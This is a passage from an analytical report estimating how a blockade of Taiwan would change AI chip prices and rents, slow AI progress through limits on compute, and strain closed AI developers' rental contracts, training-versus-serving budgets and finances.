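| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a typical one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, yet the composite index fell slightly. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. Cloud companies usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of available machines.

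Rents rose this much even though the supply of computing was growing quickly. At 2.6-fold a year, supply would have grown by about half in those five months. If the elasticity of demand was 1, demand at unchanged rents must have doubled. Part of that growth came from AI agents and coding tools. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion a quarter later.

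Newer chips became even scarcer. Tunguz (2026) reports that the rent for a B200 on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. The H100's rent on the same platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes this rise to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips. A blockade would similarly raise rents for old hardware, because buyers waiting for the next generation would have to compete for it.

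Rents rose less on longer contracts. Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* show that between May and November 2026 the B200's spot rent rose by 28%, its rent on one-year contracts by 22% and its rent on two-year contracts by 14%. Renters seem to have expected the shortage to ease. If Taiwan's plants were destroyed, renters would have no reason to expect that, and rents on long contracts might rise as fast as spot rents. There was a hint of this in April 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure hardware for later.

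By late November, accelerator rents had begun to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. New American curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may have freed some capacity for others, but the effect on the whole market should be small. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, which is only around 2% of the world's fleet.

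B200 rents doubled in six weeks, and some rents were falling again by the end of the same year, while Taiwan's factories worked at full capacity throughout. A blockade that began in the spring of 2026 would have been much worse than one that began during a glut like this one, when spare machines would delay the increase in rents by some months.

Memory prices rose more than rents did, even though no major factory had been lost. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs, were on track to be five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and those for LPDDR5, the kind used in phones, four times as high. If buyers would have bought twice as much DDR5 at the old price as its makers could supply, a fivefold increase implies a demand elasticity of only about 0.4.

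Memory is usually a modest part of a product's cost, so a server maker will pay almost any price for it when it is the last component needed. Accelerators make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so their buyers should be more sensitive to price. Some evidence from the same months supports this. Server makers raised AI server prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough.

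Those decisions also worsened the rental shortage, because chips that would have gone into service stayed off the market. A blockade could have the same effect if a few expensive parts, such as memory or network switches, delayed servers that already had their GPUs.

American export controls on China are a smaller-scale example of cutting off a country's supply of new accelerators. Reuters found in June 2023 that traders in Shenzhen were asking about $20,000 for an A100, twice the usual price. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that eight-GPU B200 servers cost about 50% more in China than in the United States.

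These black-market premiums are low for a banned product because smugglers can buy chips at the world price and add the cost of getting them across the border. If the premium grew much larger, more people would start smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources who say H100 rents have risen 20–30% since October 2025, less than the 40% that others had reported. In a blockade of Taiwan, there would be no cheaper market to hold prices down, so a premium of 50–100% is more likely a lower limit for the open market than a typical result.

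### How a market crash could hold prices down

All these estimates assume that buyers would still have money to spend. Bloomberg Economics points out that the largest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, and that TSMC's ten biggest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026. An attack on Taiwan would threaten the main supplier of all ten at the same time.

Bloomberg's model includes a financial shock in which the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, jumps by two standard deviations in a blockade and five in a war. The larger jump is similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg's economists think the real shock could be worse, because so much investment depends on optimism about AI, and a slump in that investment would add to the losses in their model.

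Lenders are already nervous, even without a blockade. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, pays about 7% interest on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want returns of 15–16%. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is about $80 million a year. After an attack, many similar companies might be unable to borrow at any rate.

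If a crash cuts the number of chips that buyers want at the old price to a fraction d of its former level, the price formula becomes multiplication by (d/s)^(1/e). The next table assumes that demand halves.

| Price of new chips if demand halves | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% of supply remains | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% of supply remains | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |

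A crash that halved demand would cancel most of the price rise from losing 62% of supply, but much less of the rise from losing 90%. With a 90% loss, the crash would have to cut demand by 90% to keep the price of new chips from rising.

Rents could instead fall. The fleet would be as large as before, or slightly larger once the last deliveries were running, so if demand for computing halved, rents would halve too, assuming an elasticity of 1. Bankrupt cloud companies would sell their servers, and used chips might become cheaper for a few months. The chips would probably keep running under new owners, because even half the usual rent would be many times the cost of their electricity.

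Low rents would also limit what buyers paid for new accelerators. Buyers might still pay several times the old price if they expected rents to recover while chips were still scarce, but not if they thought the AI boom had ended. It is therefore hard to predict whether prices would rise or fall in the first months, because that would depend on investors' mood as much as on the number of chips.

A long slump in demand seems less likely than a short one. Some AI spending comes from investors and would stop in a crash, but a growing share comes from customers who pay for AI because it saves them money. Armed forces would also want more computing in a war. Hyperscalers would have large budgets for chips but could not buy as many as they had planned. If they spent even a third of that money on a tenth of the usual supply, the average price would more than triple.

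Most plausibly, there would be a few months of confusion, when rents might even fall, and then a long rise once the last chips delivered from Taiwan were in use. With an elasticity of about 1 and no lasting slump, rents might roughly double in the first year. Prices for used chips, and for new ones on the open market, might triple. Each of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### When high prices turn into queues

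Sellers don't always charge as much as buyers would pay. Nvidia could auction its last GPUs, but doing so would anger customers it needs later and invite an investigation. Governments might also cap prices or ration chips. Buyers would then struggle to get chips even though prices hadn't risen much.

If the price stayed at its old level, buyers would still want as many chips as before. With production down by 95%, as in the first year of the worked example, one year's orders would take 20 years to fill. No company would wait that long, so a queue wouldn't work and someone would have to choose who got the chips.

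Milder queues already exist. In June 2026, CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported waits of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000 GPUs, even though cloud companies had raised some prices by as much as 34%. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies were also demanding larger advance payments and longer contracts, and that some had stopped renting out single servers.

Price controls would encourage more of this. A cloud company that couldn't raise its rental prices could require customers to buy its software or pay for three years up front. A customer with a cheap contract could sublet the machines at the market rate, as some renters were already doing in early 2026. To stop that, a government would have to control who used each chip as well as what they paid.

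The main harm from a cap on rents would be that chips stayed with companies that needed them less than others did. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes start-ups that had rented more capacity than they could use and were quietly looking for someone to take it over. High rents give such companies a good reason to pass on their spare capacity. Under a low cap, many would keep it in case they needed it later.

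A cap on the price of new chips could do more lasting damage, because high prices would help pay for new packaging plants outside Taiwan. A government could avoid this by paying manufacturers more than it charged users, with taxpayers covering the difference.

Controls would also make the shortage harder to measure. Official rents might look normal while most companies couldn't rent a server. Waiting times, the share of machines in use and black-market prices would then better show how scarce accelerators were.

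## How far AI progress depends on new chips

Developers could keep training new models on their existing accelerators, but each generation of leading models has so far used much more compute than the last. A long blockade would end that growth, and how much AI progress then slowed would depend on how well better methods could make up for the missing compute.

### How compute improves AI

More compute improves AI in three ways. Developers can train bigger models on more data. Researchers can run more experiments, training many smaller models to see which ideas work. And a finished model usually gives better answers if it does more computing for each one, for instance by reasoning at length before it replies.

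Experiments take far more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Running finished models also takes a growing share, because AI agents now do much of the coding. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for this had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, labs would have to divide their chips between running AI agents and running the experiments those agents help design.

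Algorithmic progress can partly replace compute by letting developers get the same result with less of it. If a new technique lets them match an old model with a third of the compute, each chip in effect does the work of three. Analysts multiply this efficiency by the actual compute to get "effective compute". By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

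The current pace of software progress is very uncertain, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, while several other estimates are closer to threefold. These figures include gains from better training data, so "software progress" is a more accurate name than "algorithmic progress".

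### A forecast of slower growth in compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

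OpenAI's research and training compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, according to estimates based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Its models' time horizons also grew at a roughly constant rate.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute, E:

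dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to that rate. This leads to the paper's main proposition that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

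This requires the time horizon to rise as a fixed power of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested that on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models whose size and data were inefficiently balanced. With the algorithms fixed, ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend flattened a little for the largest models.

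The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |
| One week, 50%, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because models reach the easy ones while compute is still growing fast. Once compute growth slows, progress slows too, and the gap with the old trend keeps widening. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens delays, since models can do month-long tasks half the time well before they can do them 80% of the time. The flattening may be a sign of diminishing returns, which would raise the compute needed for every milestone.

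Forecast dates for AI progress are already doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that on METR's revised tests the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that progress is strictly proportional to training compute. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that the pace will slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, part of the speed-up came from moving compute between kinds of training, which developers can't repeat indefinitely.

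The bigger limitation is that the forecast models slower growth, with OpenAI's compute still rising every year, whereas a blockade could stop the fleet growing altogether. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experimental compute is the only limit on improving algorithms, which rules out AI research that speeds itself up on fixed hardware. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth still cut the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

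### Does software progress need growing compute?

The best evidence that AI progress depends on new chips comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. They estimate that the innovations they didn't test would contribute less than another factor of ten.

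The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When the team extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

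If so, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from applying two old ones with ever more compute, and that progress would stop when compute stopped growing. Scarce compute could also lead researchers to overlook new ideas, because a method that helps only in a huge run may show little benefit in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues name semiconductor supply chains among the limits that could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

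However, their experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and did not test changes in data.

Data may explain a large part of the gains. Beren Millidge observes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, whereas the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the changes in model design since GPT-2 with the changes in training data. GPT-2 was trained mainly on about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. By 2025, public datasets were far larger and much better filtered. Patel and Han found that data contributed more, but they call it naive to conclude that work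 on the models mattered much less.

Better data would help a developer whose compute was fixed, but some of the gains depend on having a bigger model first. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without extending the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post, attributes most of the recent fall in the cost of running models to distillation. In a long shortage, those savings would run out unless developers could still train better large models.

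Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason to think that researchers would adapt to a long shortage. They describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run, so progress on fixed compute eventually stops, but they also suggest that past innovations may have favoured large runs because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that kept improving on the same hardware. A long shortage would give every developer a reason to look for them, and university laboratories with small budgets already do so to some extent.

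Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, they examined how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means labour can replace compute fairly easily and a value of 0 means extra labour is useless without extra compute.

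Their first version gave 2.58. The second gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. It measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since such experiments take more compute as the models grow. With only 27 observations, there is too little data to tell which result is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and both results could be wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

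Even under the pessimistic result, research could continue during a blockade. If the largest training runs stopped growing, a fixed fleet of chips could still run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year. However, adding AI researchers wouldn't speed up the work.

### AI researchers on a fixed amount of compute

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what people and AI agents can do with fixed hardware. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s (METR, 2026). By April 2026, AI agents had contributed four of the recent improvements. Muon, a training technique invented for the contest, has since spread widely, so researchers do not always need very large experiments to find something valuable.

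In July, METR (2026) reported six long attempts by AI agents to beat a recent record. Human contestants needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0–$3,000, depending on the model, and then their progress flattened. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, so this kind of research would become much more expensive if chip rents rose.

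Newer models do better at a related contest to reach a fixed standard in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 closed 8%. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and nobody knows how many of their improvements would work in a large model.

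Tadepalli models whether AI research could speed itself up without new chips, using a developer with a fixed number of chips and staff. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles the AI labour that a chip can supply. The second condition is harder to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of research brings 1.07 doublings of AI labour per chip, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

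The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, which a blockade would tighten. Its efficiency estimate also relies mainly on how quickly open-weight models have become cheaper to run. If distillation explains most of that drop in cost, as the sceptical post argues, efficiency might not keep improving on a fixed fleet of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from models that had gained about 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain from each point is increasing.

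Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a different obstacle, a shortage of suitable training data, would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. At present, AI systems doing research would probably reduce the effect of a blockade but not eliminate it. That could change within a year or two because the models are improving so quickly.

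### Three years without growth

Tadepalli, using an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46% of the growth in AI time horizons to software, with a range of 31–71%, and the rest to compute. If the fleet of AI chips stopped growing for three years while software kept improving at its usual pace, AI would make about 1.4 years' worth of normal progress (3 × 0.46), leaving it about 1.6 years behind where it would otherwise have been.

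Software progress would probably slow. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, if experimental compute is fixed and β is 1, software efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. They estimate that it had been growing 3.5-fold a year. Under these fixed-compute assumptions, it would rise about 4.8-fold over three years instead of 43-fold.

| Software during the three years | Normal progress achieved | Delay at the end |
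|---|---|---|
| Stops improving | None | 3 years |
| Improves ever more slowly as ideas get harder to find | 0.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Improves at its usual pace | 1.4 years (0.9–2.1) | 1.6 years (0.9–2.1) |
| Improves twice as fast as usual | 2.8 years | 0.2 years |

The first row is too pessimistic because it applies the proportional rule literally. The rule describes where growth settles in the long run, and growth would take years to settle there after a sudden halt in compute. The last row holds only if AI doubles the pace of research for three years while chips are short. A reasonable range for the delay is one to three years, and the best single guess is about two.

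Later milestones could slip much further if chip production recovered slowly. Suppose compute grew 1.5-fold a year after the halt, compared with 3.3-fold a year in the past. Under the proportional rule, AI would then progress at about a third of its old speed. A milestone that was one year away when the blockade began would arrive nearly five years late, and one three years away almost nine years late. Software progress would shorten both delays. They would also be shorter in a fairer comparison, because compute growth would probably have slowed even without a blockade.

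These estimates would no longer hold if AI research began to accelerate on fixed hardware. If software improved about 2.2 times as fast as usual throughout the three years, there would be no delay, and any faster pace would put AI ahead of the old trend. The estimates also apply to the world's total stock of chips, not any one company's share. A developer that doubled its compute by taking over a rival's chips would make a one-time gain equal to about seven months of growth at past rates. Time horizons are measured on software tasks, so they provide little evidence of how long a blockade would delay AI that can do physical work or run a business.

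A delay would give researchers more time to learn how to make powerful AI safe, but a war might leave them less able to use it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that American or Chinese leaders might first grasp the importance of very powerful AI during the fighting. The author expects that this would lead to secret government projects, attacks on data centres and assassinations, and leave little room for safety research or an agreement between the two countries. If the countries sabotaged each other badly enough, AI might be delayed much longer. The author describes these ideas as mostly speculation. Two extra years would probably help safety researchers less if their work became secret and they could no longer compare results with colleagues abroad.

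## How closed developers would keep training and serving

How a closed developer coped with a long shortage would depend largely on whether it owned its accelerators. Google owns its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mostly from companies that also compete with them.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

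Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and serving. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet |
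| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly SpaceX's own fleet |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI (2026) often has to estimate this from their electricity use and spending. This also makes the ranking of the top two uncertain.

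The five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38% and 51% of the total running at the time. The rest went to smaller developers, other cloud customers and uses such as choosing which ads people see. During a blockade, a leading developer could therefore keep growing for a while by outbidding other users.

A later blockade would leave less room for this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and expected each company's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold that year, their combined share would reach 23–31% by the end of 2026.

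Google doesn't rent its computing power from another company, but it has promised much of it to others. It expected just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which serves Gemini models to companies and rents machines to customers such as Anthropic. In a shortage, Google would have to choose between DeepMind's research and paying customers. It has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so cutting off Anthropic's compute would reduce the value of Google's stake.

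Even Google rents some chips. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs starting in October 2026, according to capefearadvisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Google could leave the deal or take fewer chips if SpaceX delivered them late.

### What a rental contract would protect

In its October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rivals from which it rents compute, might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). How easily they could do that depends on their contracts with Anthropic.

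OpenAI's *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, signed in May 2025, gives it strong protection. CoreWeave can suspend service only for agreed maintenance, a legal order, unpaid bills or force majeure, which means an event beyond a company's control, such as war, that prevents it from doing what it promised. A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't stop a server already running in Texas, so CoreWeave would have no obvious excuse for taking the server from OpenAI and renting it to a higher bidder.

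Force majeure would matter more for servers that CoreWeave hadn't yet delivered. CoreWeave wouldn't be liable for the delay, and OpenAI wouldn't pay for the missing service. After 30 days, OpenAI could cancel the order and get its advance payments back, but would then struggle to find other chips.

The companies might also argue over whether the clause applied. It covers acts of war, government restrictions and "similar unforeseeable" events that a company can't reasonably get around. If CoreWeave could still buy GPUs at five times the old price, OpenAI might say that CoreWeave should buy them.

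Contracts vary a good deal, even with the same cloud provider. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, excuses only CoreWeave in a force majeure event. It also lets CoreWeave limit Meta's service at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance, network security or a government demand.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX looks much riskier. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX also trains its own Grok models on one of the two clusters it rents out, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk wrote on X that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back".

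Losing these machines would affect customers quickly. The Colossus 1 data centre has more than 220,000 GPUs, and Anthropic planned to use the rented capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3–5 billion, partly for spare capacity elsewhere, but in a blockade there might be none available.

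Anthropic has software that spreads its work across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, so it could use almost any machines it found. This gives it some protection against relying on one provider of computing capacity, but little against a blockade. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, reports that much of Anthropic's capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia.

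A blockade would also interrupt expansion that developers have already arranged. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When it leases chips directly, it secures the building before committing to the chips.

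That makes sense while new chips keep getting better, but in a blockade Anthropic could end up with finished data centres and no chips to put in them. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years and require some payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. The force majeure terms in each contract would determine how much it still had to pay for empty buildings.

### The conflict between training and serving

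A developer can use most of its accelerators either to serve customers or to develop new models. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after giving more to research and training in 2024. Both uses can grow when the fleet is growing fast, but in a blockade a developer would have to cut one to expand the other.

Suppose a developer with a fixed fleet uses 40% of it for serving. Each year, customers want six times as much work from its models, while better software cuts the compute needed for each task to a third. The compute needed for serving then doubles every year.

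| Share of the fleet | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for serving | 40% | 80% | 160% |
| Left for research and training | 60% | 20% | None |

If serving starts with a share s of the fleet and its needs multiply by g each year, it will need the whole fleet after ln(1/s) ÷ ln g years. In this example, that takes about 1.3 years. If serving started at 50%, it would take one year. If it started at 40% but its needs grew by only 50% a year, it would take 2.3 years.

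A developer that doubled its fleet by taking over other users' machines would gain one more year at the rate in the example. The leading developers couldn't all do this, because they already use a large part of the world's compute.

A sensible developer would keep some compute for research, because research reduces the compute that serving needs. If the developer in the example stopped research and its software stopped improving, the compute needed for serving would grow sixfold each year instead of doubling, and serving would fill the fleet in about six months. Research on efficiency would therefore be one of the last things to cut.

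Large experiments would probably be among the first things developers cut. Final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If that share was the same in 2025, they used only about 5% of its total compute. A developer with 20% of its chips left for research could still train another model of the same size, but it would have far fewer chips for experiments on how to improve it.

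Some chips could alternate between training and serving. Customers use AI less at night, so developers could use idle machines for reinforcement learning, which is similar work to serving because it consists largely of having a model attempt practice problems. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, would be harder to fit around customers because it occupies whole clusters for weeks. Older clusters could take over more of the serving. SpaceX moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2 when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

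### How developers would ration their models

Raising prices would be the simplest way to protect research. Suppose the developer in the example never let serving take more than 60% of its fleet. If prices fell in line with costs, customers would want 160% of the fleet after two years. With an elasticity of demand of 1, the developer would have to charge 2.7 times as much for each unit of compute to keep serving within its limit.

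Customers might still pay less for the same task. After two years, each task would need a ninth of the compute it needed at the start, so even with the shortage it would cost about 30% of its original price, compared with 11% if supply had kept up. Prices would rise only if efficiency improved much more slowly, which is quite possible with so little compute left for research.

In the shortages of 2025 and 2026, developers often limited usage instead of raising their advertised prices. OpenAI temporarily restricted ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025 because too many people were using it. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers that August and tightened limits at busy times in March 2026. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that demand had consistently exceeded the available compute.

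Companies that resell access to closed models have less choice. In June 2025, the coding tool Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan so that heavy users paid closer to what the underlying models cost. After customers complained about unexpected bills, Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

Developers have also moved customers to smaller models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, but had too few GPUs to give it to all paying customers at once. It withdrew the model from its service for software developers in July and recommended a cheaper one. When GPT-5 launched in August, ChatGPT began automatically sending easier questions to a faster model. In a blockade, a developer might keep its largest model for a few customers with valuable work, or use it mainly to train smaller ones.

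Past limits could be temporary because more chips were on the way. Anthropic, for instance, relieved its shortage in 2026 partly by renting Colossus 1. During a long blockade, developers would have to keep tightening the limits as demand grew. Free users would probably lose access first, although some developers might keep a basic free service to attract future customers or sell advertising.

Closed developers would find it easier to raise prices for businesses that pay for each use. These businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many have no long-term commitment, so Anthropic could probably raise their prices quickly, but they could also leave.

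### Who would have enough money

Scarcity could make a developer with enough chips very profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If it had raised prices by 50% and lost 25% of its usage, its revenue would have risen to about $13 billion. Its compute bill would have stayed about the same while its existing contracts lasted, and it could have moved 25% of its serving chips to research.

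Much of that gain would go to the companies that rent out the chips once the contracts ended. SpaceX could demand a higher rent after 90 days, but a cloud company with a five-year contract would have to wait for it to expire. Developers that owned their chips could keep the whole gain.

A market crash would create the opposite problem, because developers have promised to pay for compute long before they know how many customers they will have. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts $630 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure deals, about 70% of them non-cancellable. Other totals range from $542 billion to the roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), partly because the prospectus contains several overlapping measures.

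Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than five years of compute at the second-quarter rate. But its bills will rise steeply as new contracts begin. Tully reports that the company expected to raise about $100 billion more by selling shares. That would be very difficult just after an attack on Taiwan.

The companies that rent out chips have more debt. By November 2025, CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and another $34 billion of lease payments on contracts due to start by 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Its quarterly interest bill had tripled in a year to $311 million. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha names a contract with OpenAI in its definitions, which suggests that the lenders watch closely whether OpenAI can keep paying.

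Investors have also tried to make loans secured by the chips themselves. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. In a blockade, lenders whose chips were already installed would be fairly safe, because another user would want the chips if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders who had financed a building still waiting for its chips could lose heavily.

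Google and Meta would be the least likely to fail, since they own large fleets of accelerators and make money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic would have valuable products to sell but could fail if investors panicked before higher prices raised their revenue. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Smaller closed developers that lose money and rent accelerators by the month would be the most likely to fail.

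Some closed developers would probably sell themselves before they ran out of money. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a struggling developer, and Amazon hired many of Adept's. In a blockade, buyers would also want a developer's compute contracts. OpenAI can transfer its CoreWeave contract in a merger without CoreWeave's consent. Meta's contract, however, lets CoreWeave end it if one of CoreWeave's direct competitors buys the customer. Terms like Meta's would discourage takeovers by other cloud companies, which include most of the firms rich enough to buy a leading developer.

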